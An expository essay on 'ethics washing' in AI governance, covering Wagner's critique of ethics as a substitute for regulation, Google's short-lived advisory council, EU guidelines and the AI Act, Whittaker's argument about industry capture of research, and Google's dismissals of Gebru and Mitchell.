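# Ethics Washing: AI Ethics Scholars' Case Against Corporate Self-Governance

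## Ethics washing and Ben Wagner's argument that ethics replaces regulation

Some scholars of artificial intelligence (AI) ethics argue that AI companies use self-governance to keep regulation away. They call this ethics washing, which means using ethical principles, boards or teams to look responsible while avoiding binding constraint. The name follows "greenwashing", a show of environmental concern in place of environmental action. Self-governance covers the rules and oversight that a company sets for itself and can change or drop on its own, such as a list of principles, an ethics board or an internal review team. Regulation covers rules that a public authority sets and an outside body enforces with penalties. A voluntary accord with a government, like the White House accord of September 2026, counts as self-governance if nobody can enforce it.

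The charge of ethics washing took shape in the late 2010s, when many companies were publishing AI principles. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, traces this to a series of scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data and Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. In one count he cites, 2 of 36 prominent statements of AI principles dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Another count found 84 sets of guidelines worldwide by 2019, none of them from Africa or South America. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind (Google's AI subsidiary) and Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, set up ethics teams or boards that, according to Green, had no authority to veto a project.

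Green defines ethics washing as a company's use of ethical language to reduce scrutiny and avoid regulations that would demand real concessions. Because this definition depends on motive, the charge is hard to prove, since a sincere board and a cynical one can publish the same principles. A related fault is ethics shopping, in which a company picks the ethical framework that least limits what it already does, and with 84 sets of guidelines it has plenty to choose from. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) offer a usable test for honest ethical work, which is that people reflect before they act and have some freedom to choose differently. A review that can advise on how to launch a product, but never on whether to launch it, fails this test however sincere the reviewers are.

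Sources disagree about who coined "ethics washing". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits a talk that Chris Marsden gave at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. You On AI's *Ethics Washing*, an online reference page, credits the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on a European Commission expert group on AI and wrote about it in April 2019. The dates suggest that Marsden used the term earlier, though Metzinger probably did more to spread it.

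### Wagner's argument

Ben Wagner was an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business when he wrote his five-page chapter, which he calls a provocation. He argues, roughly, that ethical commitments are not binding and give no legal recourse to people harmed by a breach. Companies and governments nevertheless present them as a policy option, at a time when everyone agrees that something must be done but few can say what. In his account, making these commitments is easy and reduces the pressure for law, so ethics takes the place of regulation.

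The premise that ethical commitments bind no one is true almost by definition. A small exception is that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its own policies, so a published promise may have some legal force. But a company, which cannot repeal a statute, can usually escape this obligation by withdrawing its promise.

There is decent evidence that companies offer ethics as an alternative to law. Green cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley in which people at industry workshops routinely described ethics as the self-regulation they needed to stave off government rules. Wagner's evidence on governments comes from the European Commission.

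Wagner's argument depends most on the claim about pressure, which he supports least. He writes that the debate on ethical technology "runs in parallel to the increasing resistance to any regulation at all", but two trends can run in parallel without either causing the other. His examples are a United Nations forum on internet governance that has no means of implementing anything, and proposals from Microsoft and the RAND Corporation to have cyberattacks attributed by bodies in which states would play little or no part. These examples show hostility to state power, but none is an ethics initiative, so they cannot show that ethics produced that hostility.

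The two cases he examines in more detail are better. One concerns DeepMind, which had received the health records of 1.6 million people from a London hospital trust without a legal basis. On a 2018 panel, which DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* places at the Conference on World Affairs, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted, but she accepted no responsibility for the records and blamed the British government. Wagner concludes that a company can pass its own ethical test while the law is being broken, and that nobody has settled whether that test or the law takes priority.

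DeepMind's speaker had some justification, although a hospital trust is not the government. Britain's data protection regulator had ruled in July 2017 that the hospital trust broke the law, because the trust was legally responsible for the records. The case doesn't fit Wagner's larger argument well, since the law on health data already existed and the regulator had already applied it. In the panel exchange, the company evaded a legal complaint by talking about its ethics, but this didn't prevent any law from being passed.

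The European case fits Wagner's argument better. In 2018 the Commission announced that it would draw up ethics guidelines for AI "on the basis of" the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why, if the rights are the basis, the Commission did not call for their implementation. The guidelines were also to build on principles from the Commission's advisory group on ethics. These covered human dignity, added sustainability, which has no direct counterpart among the rights, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. The group had thus chosen among rights that are not supposed to be optional. It had itself warned of "ethics shopping", though it saw the danger in a patchwork of differing regulations.

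Wagner calls the result "potential" fundamental rights, which nobody can claim in court. The Commission hinted that it might legislate if companies ignored the guidelines, but didn't say when or how. In Wagner's reading, the rights would therefore become enforceable only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough. Absurdly, a company that wants people to have enforceable rights against AI systems would seem to have a reason to violate the guidelines, since compliance prevents legislation.

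One reply to Wagner's question is that the Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law, and binds private companies directly only in limited cases. Guidelines on respecting the same rights therefore covered companies that the Charter mostly did not. But binding those companies would have required legislation, which Wagner wanted the Commission to specify, so the reply ends up supporting his argument.

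### Six criteria, and Google's council of 2019

Wagner does not propose to abolish ethical frameworks. He separates "thick" approaches to governing technology, which deserve to be taken seriously, from "thin" ones, and he applies the distinction to frameworks built on human rights as well as to those built on ethics. A thick approach must at a minimum have:

1. early and regular participation by all the outside groups with a stake in the matter;
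2. a mechanism for independent external oversight, which need not be public;
3. transparent procedures that show why decisions were taken;
4. a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing some values over others;
5. a guarantee that ethics does not substitute for fundamental or human rights;
6. a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, and of what happens when the two conflict.

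Google soon provided a good test with an advisory council that never met. It announced the eight-member council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), planning four meetings that year on problems such as face recognition. Employees protested at once against the inclusion of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. More than 2,300 of them had signed a petition by the time Google closed the council on 4 April, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

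The council partly met the standard for participation. Its members came from outside Google: five academics, the head of a drone company, and the presidents of two think tanks, one of them a former diplomat. No civil liberties group or trade union had a seat. Google also did not involve the members early. According to *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* by Bryson (2019), who was a member, the first meeting was to "stress test" a face recognition policy that Google had already drafted internally. The members would have spent a full day on it, at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from them.

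Google's external council did not provide independent oversight. The three-sentence mandate in its founding document (Google, 2019) was to consider complex challenges and provide perspectives "to inform our work". The document gave the council no power to see projects, demand answers or stop anything. 9to5Google (2019) reported that the hardest questions stayed with a group of senior experts and a council of senior executives inside the company. Vox described a seat on the external council as unpaid and "toothless".

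Google's plans for transparency were a little better, because it intended to publish a report summarising the discussions, but it did not commit to saying which advice it followed or why. Its statement on the closure was a few sentences long. Bryson, who had defended her decision to stay, later wrote in posts reproduced by Business Insider (2019) that she had expected Google to have some process "for either communicating or improving decisions", and that those who called her naive were right.

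The council comes closest to meeting the demand for standards, because it was to work from a published list, Google's AI Principles of June 2018. But in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which calls the list's stability into question. The founding document does not mention rights or law, so the council fails the demand for a statement about conflicts with law. The council never gave any advice, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have substituted for rights.

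Bryson says the people she spoke to at Google seemed profoundly disturbed by what face recognition could do. She argues that companies must obey the law when it comes but cannot wait for it. Her defence is a reasonable case for a council as a stopgap, which Wagner's criteria do not rule out. But it does not excuse the council's design, because even a stopgap could have had the power to demand reasons.

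DeepMind had tried a more substantial form of oversight. Taylor and Dencik describe a review panel for its health business whose members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers to investigate. The panel publicly voiced concern about whether DeepMind's health arm could keep patient data away from the profit-making side of Google. In 2018, as Google absorbed that arm, the panel was disbanded, "possibly a victim of its own success". The panel would have done well on oversight and transparency, but none of Wagner's six criteria covers whether the company can abolish the body that oversees it. That seems a strange omission from a theory about self-governance as a substitute for law, since a company's power to abolish its overseer is most of the difference between self-governance and law.

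### Did ethics guidelines hold back European law?

The Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, and Green counts only four ethicists. Metzinger, one of the four, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out. Industry members insisted on removing that phrase and the word "non-negotiable" from the text, and both were removed. Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with some of the drafting, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

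Metzinger also made a causal claim that Wagner barely develops. In March 2019 he told the European Parliament, in testimony that Taylor and Dencik quote, that industry cultivates ethical debates to delay or avoid enforceable law. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject.

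The EU still went on to regulate AI. The Commission issued a White Paper, a step between guidelines and legislation, in February 2020, and two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Since February 2025 the Act has drawn red lines by banning some uses outright, including "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The heaviest obligations, on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay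 them, in most cases until as late as December 2027.

If Wagner's thesis is that ethics guidelines prevent regulation, the EU's AI Act is a counterexample, since it followed the EU's own guidelines. Whether guidelines delay regulation is harder to judge. Two years passed between the guidelines and the bill, and some of that time may well have been lost to debate of the kind Metzinger describes. But the EU's general data protection law took more than six years from proposal to application without such guidelines, while the AI Act's first bans applied less than four years after the proposal. The Act's preamble also cites the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles, noting that they were non-binding, which is direct evidence that they helped prepare the law. Ethics had little to do with the proposed postponement, which the Commission attributed to late technical standards and the burden on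 business. On balance, the guidelines look more like a rough draft of the law than a replacement for it, though they may have delayed it.

Europe may be the easy case, though, because the Commission that took office in late 2019 had promised to legislate. Metzinger had already written that only a new Commission could realistically draw the red lines. Guidelines could have had a different effect under a government that didn't intend to legislate, and the European record provides no evidence either way.

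### What companies use ethics for

Much therefore depends on what companies are trying to do. Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik studied this from 2014 to 2019 by observing firms and industry events and interviewing those involved. They ended with a small set of interviews in Europe with activists, an ethicist, company staff and a member of a corporate ethics committee. They found that aims varied considerably. Some in the field saw ethical discussion as a way to keep the digital economy running without interruption from law, a view nearly identical to Wagner's thesis. Others used it to limit damage to their reputation or treated it as a branch of corporate social responsibility. The bigger firms saw it as a kind of insurance against public panic.

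The main audience for the ethics process at Palantir, a data analytics company that critics attack for its work with US immigration authorities, seems to have been its staff. The process may be ethics washing, but it has little to do with preventing legislation. Courtney Bowman, who co-directed the company's privacy and civil liberties team, said it helped to win over recruits from left-leaning universities who would otherwise have refused to work there. When asked whether his team or the company's outside advisers could veto a project, he said he "wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto".

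Taylor and Dencik also observed that companies tend to publish guidelines when their reputation is suffering and they face possible regulation. This timing suggests that the guidelines are meant to avoid regulation, but a company that had honestly learned from a scandal would publish at the same moment. The bluntest statements in their study that ethics is about avoiding regulation come from two critics, Metzinger and Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation. The absence of such statements from company staff proves little, because an employee who runs an ethics programme would be unlikely to say so.

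This variety counts against blanket versions of the charge, such as the claim in Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) that it is naive to credit "techno-capitalists" with any legitimate interest in ethics. Taylor and Dencik's material on governments also counts against them. Germany gave its data ethics commission the task of suggesting legislation, while Britain made its equivalent purely advisory, against the recommendation of a parliamentary committee. An ethics panel can contribute to legislation or substitute for it, depending on what the government wants from the panel.

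### Ethics bashing

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts most of the case against companies but objects when some critics dismiss ethics as such because companies misuse it. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) calls this dismissal "ethics bashing". Her examples include the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked at a conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics", and the lawyer Paul Nemitz, who asked which AI problems can be left to ethics and which need enforceable, democratic law.

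Bietti objects that Nemitz's question treats ethics and law as alternatives when they depend on each other. People who write, interpret and apply laws make moral judgments as they do so. Someone who says that face recognition needs a statute rather than a code of conduct has already made a moral argument about what companies owe to the people they scan. In the fuller 2021 version of her argument, Bietti holds that it would be better to say that ethics, properly understood, requires effective laws and outside checks. Critics can then condemn a corporate ethics board on ethical grounds and keep the vocabulary they need to explain what is wrong with it.

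She argues that ethics work inside a company does little for society because management funds it and sets its limits, a dependence that Meredith Whittaker analyses as capture. The work loses much of its value as inquiry when those who do it may ask how to fix an algorithm's errors but not whether the police should have the algorithm at all. Even good work can persuade the public that a disputed practice is now acceptable. She says that IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in June 2020 after the protests over George Floyd's death, not because of its internal ethics process. Yet she also mentions that Axon's ethics board recognised the need for public oversight of the technology. In that case, a company's own board added to the pressure for law, contrary to Wagner's argument that ethics replaces regulation.

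Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, worries instead that criticism of AI can become a way to hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Metzinger never turned to ethics bashing. In an interview with the German academic magazine *Forschung & Lehre* (2021), he rejected the suggestion that insisting on ethical standards had been a mistake and called the basic European idea exactly right.

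Bietti's objection applies only partly to Wagner. He does write that ethics is distinct from law and human rights, which is the separation she attacks. But he admits that his picture is unfair to the many people who think carefully about ethical frameworks, and he holds that ethics is more than a way to pre-empt the law. In his account, law and ethics exist side by side, and both can improve how people behave. They meet in the design of technology, where he finds that advocates of privacy, human rights and ethical design largely agree in their practical advice. He objects to ethics replacing regulation, which he thinks harms ethics too, because there is not much reason for anyone to take a framework seriously once a company can adopt it at will and ignore it without consequence.

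## Meredith Whittaker's argument that companies capture their critics

Meredith Whittaker headed Google's Open Research Group and, while still at the company, co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. She left Google in 2019 and is now president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that a few technology companies have made academic AI research dependent on them, including research meant to judge their products. She calls this capture: researchers rely on a company for money, data, computing power or jobs, and this skews what they study and say. Bietti worries about ethics staff employed by a company, but Whittaker thinks the problem extends to people who have never worked for such a company.

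Whittaker attributes recent progress in AI to concentrated data and computing power rather than to scientific breakthroughs. Her early example is AlexNet, a program whose success at recognising objects in 2012 set off the current boom. Only a few companies own enough data and computing power, so academics at the front of the field need access that these companies can grant or refuse. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists other ties she describes, such as company-sponsored doctorates, company offices on campuses, and a partnership on "fairness" between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation.

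In her account, this dependence affects which questions researchers ask and who gets a hearing. In *The steep cost of capture*, a reader's commentary on the article, Shah (2025) describes the mechanism as researchers pleasing their donors by praising large language models and ostracising sceptics. Policymakers then lose the independent knowledge they need to regulate. Whittaker's example is the US National Security Commission on AI, a body full of technology executives, which called for "democratizing" access to AI research. She expects most of the public money for such schemes to end up with the companies that rent out computing power.

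Her claim about breakthroughs is overstated. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a real technical advance when Google researchers published it in 2017. But this barely weakens her argument, because universities face the same costs whatever caused the progress.

Shah raises a more serious objection: OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also acquired the data, talent and computing power to build leading models. To him, this looks more like a race to commercialise an expensive technology than a few monopolists fooling everyone else. He concedes that researchers still depend on the industry's goodwill. Whittaker and two colleagues had answered part of the objection in a 2023 article, quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*, arguing that nearly every start-up trains its systems on computers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Whittaker, David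 Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West argue that freely downloadable models don't solve the problem either. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2025), openness allows some outside scrutiny but doesn't by itself reduce the concentration of power.

### The comparison with Cold War science

Whittaker compares the industry's position with the US military's influence on science during the Cold War. In a passage that Shah quotes, she writes that this influence served "to punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency". She cites press reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". According to these reports, a Pentagon official sought like-minded scientists for the project in 1986, and in 1992 the army accused one of its critics of falsifying his credentials.

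The comparison holds in that a rich patron controls something scientists need and can withhold it from those who object. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, finds further parallels in a history of Cold War science, including the scientist who hides consulting work for industry while gaining influence in government and the technologist who insists that only more development of dangerous systems can protect society.

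The Cold War analogy fails in other respects. The Pentagon answered to an elected Congress that could cut its budget, and no public body has that power over Google's research. Companies can't classify a university's work as secret, and a scholar who falls out with one company can approach a rival. *The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023) describes Cold War science, outside its secret projects, as "a continent of open research", whereas AI companies now keep much of their basic technical information to themselves. Many elite physicists also had influence over policy themselves and used it, as Bridger (2011) notes in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*.

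The military has also never stopped funding academic AI research. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) examines the Pentagon's recent calls for research proposals and finds that labeling work "basic research" lets academics avoid moral questions about its military uses. The Pentagon may therefore be the easiest source of replacement funding for an academic who gives up Google's money.

### "Weakest critics" and bias bounties

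Whittaker argues that technology companies capture critics as well as punish them. In passages that the sociologist Antonio Casilli circulated, she writes that companies neutralise criticism partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics". She means AI ethics institutions and coalitions that turn the companies' power into an abstract question of governance, take the industry's present form for granted and treat the spread of AI as inevitable.

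Whittaker also criticizes technical remedies such as bias bounties, which are prizes for finding discriminatory errors in a system, modelled on the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants. A bounty might reward someone who shows that the software marks down women, but not someone who shows that employers shouldn't rank people this way. Whittaker objects that this makes discrimination look like bad code and elite engineers look like the proper judges of it. Scholars who study race and economic power but don't have computing degrees have no place in the exercise.

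Still, women who apply for those jobs are better off if somebody fixes the software. A partial remedy does harm only if it displaces a better one, and Whittaker asserts this more than she demonstrates it. The phrase "weakest critics" also risks circularity, because it would be easy to call a critic weak because a company funds her. But Whittaker's description offers an independent criterion, since one could count how often the work of funded and unfunded groups asks whether a system should exist at all.

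Wagner faults ethics for lacking force, while Whittaker faults the conditions under which people produce it. An ethics board with a veto would meet much of his objection, but she would expect its members to use the veto rarely if their laboratories ran on the company's computing credits. Binding law wouldn't fully satisfy her either, because legislators who rely on captured experts may write weak laws. Her argument resembles the older idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules or regulators meant to constrain it. In *Capital and CHI*, Gilbert (2025) applies the same analogy to research on how people interact with computers. He suggests that a study of how to reduce misinformation online may really be a study of how to make government regulation of the platforms less likely.

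### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how many academics have ties to technology companies, which Whittaker's essay does not do. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies. They could establish the funding history of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had received company money at some point. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, the figure was 19 out of 33, or 58 per cent. It rose to 32 out of 33 when they also counted graduate funding and past employment, including internships.

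These figures are imprecise because another 16 professors with ethics papers had published too little about their funding to classify. The true share with direct company funding could lie between 39 and 71 per cent. The figures also treat one small award early in a career the same as funding for a laboratory's whole budget. Among all AI professors at these universities, the share was also 58 per cent, so companies seem to have funded ethics researchers about as often as everyone else in AI. This is consistent with general dependence on company money, but it does not support the idea that companies single out ethicists, let alone weak ones.

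The project's name alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954 tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with the people responsible for protecting public health, and set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 the body boasted that it had provided more than $130 million in funding and supported work that led to nearly 2,600 papers. The people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, and they favoured research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding can serve the same four purposes: improving their public image, influencing universities, steering research questions and finding receptive academics.

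The brothers acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files and revealed their intentions, but the brothers say they cannot prove similar intentions in technology companies. They also grant that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that an algorithm's harm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They chose the comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which is an awkward tactic in a paper about bias. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". But Google had itself used funding as grounds to question a campaign group's work, which Google's rival Oracle was paying for.

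### Grants and computing power

More recent figures suggest that company grants are a small part of the problem. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 per cent acknowledged company funding and 51 per cent acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The company share peaked at 11 per cent in 2020 and fell to 9 per cent by 2022. These company figures are lower bounds, since authors sometimes omit their funders and companies also help with computing power or data. Company-funded papers were influential, with a median of 86 citations against 44 for those with public or non-profit funding.

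The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), attributes over 90 per cent of notable new models in 2025 to industry. Developers released most of that year's notable models without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago.

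Whittaker's argument is therefore stronger about resources than about grants, but it doesn't apply equally to all research. Someone who wants to know how a leading model was trained depends on the company that trained it, but a lawyer working on liability or a sociologist interviewing people denied loans by an algorithm doesn't need a supercomputer.

### Telling capture from agreement

None of these figures shows that money changed a finding. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviews better evidence from other fields. Studies funded by drug companies routinely report greater benefits from treatments than other studies do, and scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer.

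Critics of technology companies compare the statistical standards used in research involving Meta. When measuring the benefits of its platform for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold, a 10 per cent probability of so large a result arising by chance. In a collaboration on the 2020 US election, researchers found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. They judged this not significant after a correction raised that probability from 1.5 to 7.6 per cent, though it would have passed the lenient threshold. The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't establish bias, because such corrections are good practice in a study that tests many outcomes.

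*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) bears more directly on Whittaker's claim about which questions researchers ask. Half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and most of these ties were undisclosed. Research with ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. But companies may have funded people who were already interested in other topics.

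Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a process they call "industrial selection", in which a company picks researchers to fund whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. These researchers publish more and win promotion, so the field moves towards the company's view even though nobody changes their mind or does anything dishonest. A scholar can sincerely agree with her funder and still be part of a captured field, so asking her whether the money influenced her would reveal very little.

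Better evidence would come from comparing researchers who narrowly won company grants with those who narrowly missed them. If the two groups' topics or conclusions diverged afterwards, the money probably had an effect. One would also need the rejected proposals to see whether companies selected against good work that threatened their business. It would also help to know whether support tends to stop after a researcher publishes criticism. If companies were only funding good research, their decisions should not depend on whether its conclusions suit them.

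Without such tests, the theory of capture can become impossible to refute. If silence shows fear, and criticism shows only that companies tolerate weak critics, nothing academics do could count against it. Gilbert is an awkward case for the theory, since he discloses funding from Alphabet, Yahoo, Microsoft and Meta in a paper that uses Marx to argue that capital shapes his own field. Replying that his paper threatens no product is weak, because something similar could be said about any critic. A better reply is that capture is a claim about rates, so one outspoken grant-holder doesn't refute it, just as one healthy old smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and cancer. This reply seems right to me in principle, but defenders must then measure the rates, and the Grey Hoodie Project counted funding without comparing what funded and unfunded scholars wrote.

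### What Whittaker asks of scholars and workers

Whittaker asks scholars, advocates and policymakers to name capture openly and discuss the compromises their own positions involve. She expects this to be uncomfortable, because academics and company researchers are often close colleagues. She also wants academics and technology workers to organise to protect one another from retaliation. Mohamed Abdalla's interview with Williams helps explain why Whittaker doesn't leave this to individual conscience: the first person to give up company money is the most likely to suffer for it.

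Abdalla proposes a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, though he doubts it will happen. Such a body could prevent industrial selection, since companies would no longer choose whom to fund, but it wouldn't give academics their own computing power. Stanford HAI has argued for a national research cloud that would, but Whittaker suspects this kind of scheme of returning public money to the same companies.

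A third option is an institute that takes no company money. The Distributed AI Research Institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations, and its founder planned to find other donors if its work antagonised a funder. By comparison, *Silicon Sovereigns* puts Google's spending on DeepMind at $1.5 billion, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research.

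## The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as evidence

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social effects of AI. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Google dismissed Mitchell eleven weeks after Gebru left. The two cases matter to critics of self-governance because the team had looked like proof that a company could employ its own critics.

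The team did have some influence. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, credits it with getting the assumption that engineers are men removed from Gmail's suggested replies. The team also devised Model Cards, which describe for the public where an algorithm works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. It helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling the technology for almost any use.

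### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell and other members of the team joined them. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", reviewed earlier research on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. It contained no new experiments.

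Bender gave a draft to reporters, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarises four risks in it. The first is that training models takes a lot of money and electricity, which favours rich organisations, while climate change hurts marginalised communities most. The draft cited an estimate that training one model with an especially wasteful method emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. The estimate for BERT, the model behind Google's search engine, was more than 400 times smaller, about the same as for a return flight between New York and San Francisco.

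The second risk is that there is too much training text to check for racist and sexist language, and it over-represents countries where more people are online. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns that large models draw effort away from systems that might understand language, and that fluent text makes it easy to deceive people. The paper's claim that these models only manipulate language looks weaker now than in 2020.

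Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, knew about the paper in October and told Gebru he would learn from reading it. According to Simonite, it passed internal review before the authors submitted it to a conference. Dean later wrote that they had given Google only a day to review it and had not followed the proper process. Both accounts could be true, since a reviewer can approve a paper quickly.

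On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google team's names from it by the 27th. Samy Bengio, who managed Gebru and Mitchell, then read Gebru a list of objections from a document that Kacholia had told him not to send her. They included a complaint that the paper was too bleak and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. Gebru did not know who had written the document. She sent a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper, and Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had complied.

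Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had prepared her team. In the other, to a mailing list for women at the Google Brain laboratory, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and called its diversity programmes a waste of time. On 2 December, Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed, saying that parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager.

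### Two disputed departures

Google says that Gebru resigned. She had written that she would leave if it refused her conditions, but Google chose an earlier date than she had asked for and gave her conduct as a reason for it, which an employer accepting a resignation would not normally need to do. Gebru says she was fired, which seems closer to what happened, although she had offered to give up the job.

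Dean explained the order by saying that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of this work, but described it as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company's reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean may have sincerely thought it was poor, but authors usually fix missing citations by adding them, and Gebru had asked what to change.

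Gebru attributed her removal to censorship, racism and sexism. Yet on 14 December she told MIT Technology Review that she was still trying to work out what had happened, and doubted that it was "just about this paper". She had already clashed with managers over the treatment of women at Google. One colleague told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Google said it told her so little because managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

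Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email. On 20 January 2021, Google suspended her, saying that she had set off a security alarm, and it dismissed her on 19 February. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* quotes a company statement accusing her of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Simonite's sources say that she was retrieving her own notes on alleged discrimination, while a source told Axios that she was looking for evidence to support Gebru's claims.

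These accounts don't contradict each other, because notes on discrimination at work could easily contain confidential documents and colleagues' personal details. The charge of retaliation depends on whether Google would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for running the same script. Google released nothing to help answer this. It also withheld the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's exit, which it completed on the day it dismissed Mitchell.

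By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called Gebru's removal "unprecedented research censorship". Her former team asked Google's chief executive for an apology and her reinstatement. Dean eventually said he was sorry that Google had not shown more sensitivity, but the company did not reinstate her. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google.

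Google then put its "responsible AI" teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and made progress on diversity a factor in senior managers' performance reviews. Gebru had asked Google to show researchers who was judging their work, and Google responded by requiring more input from lawyers and product teams on research into sensitive or commercial topics.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reported that Google had tightened its control over research papers that year. Researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects, including face analysis, race, gender, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the policy began in June. Reuters could not determine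 whether "Stochastic Parrots" had gone through this review.

In at least three cases, officials asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. One paper examined recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube users see next. Its draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, and a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version said that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors had removed every reference to Google products.

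The censorship was partial. The same manager added that the authors need not hide from "the real challenges". Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, it came out with that finding intact but without a discussion of how such disclosures might break the law. That discussion may have been the most useful part for someone deciding whether to regulate language models.

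### From two dismissals to a verdict on ethics teams

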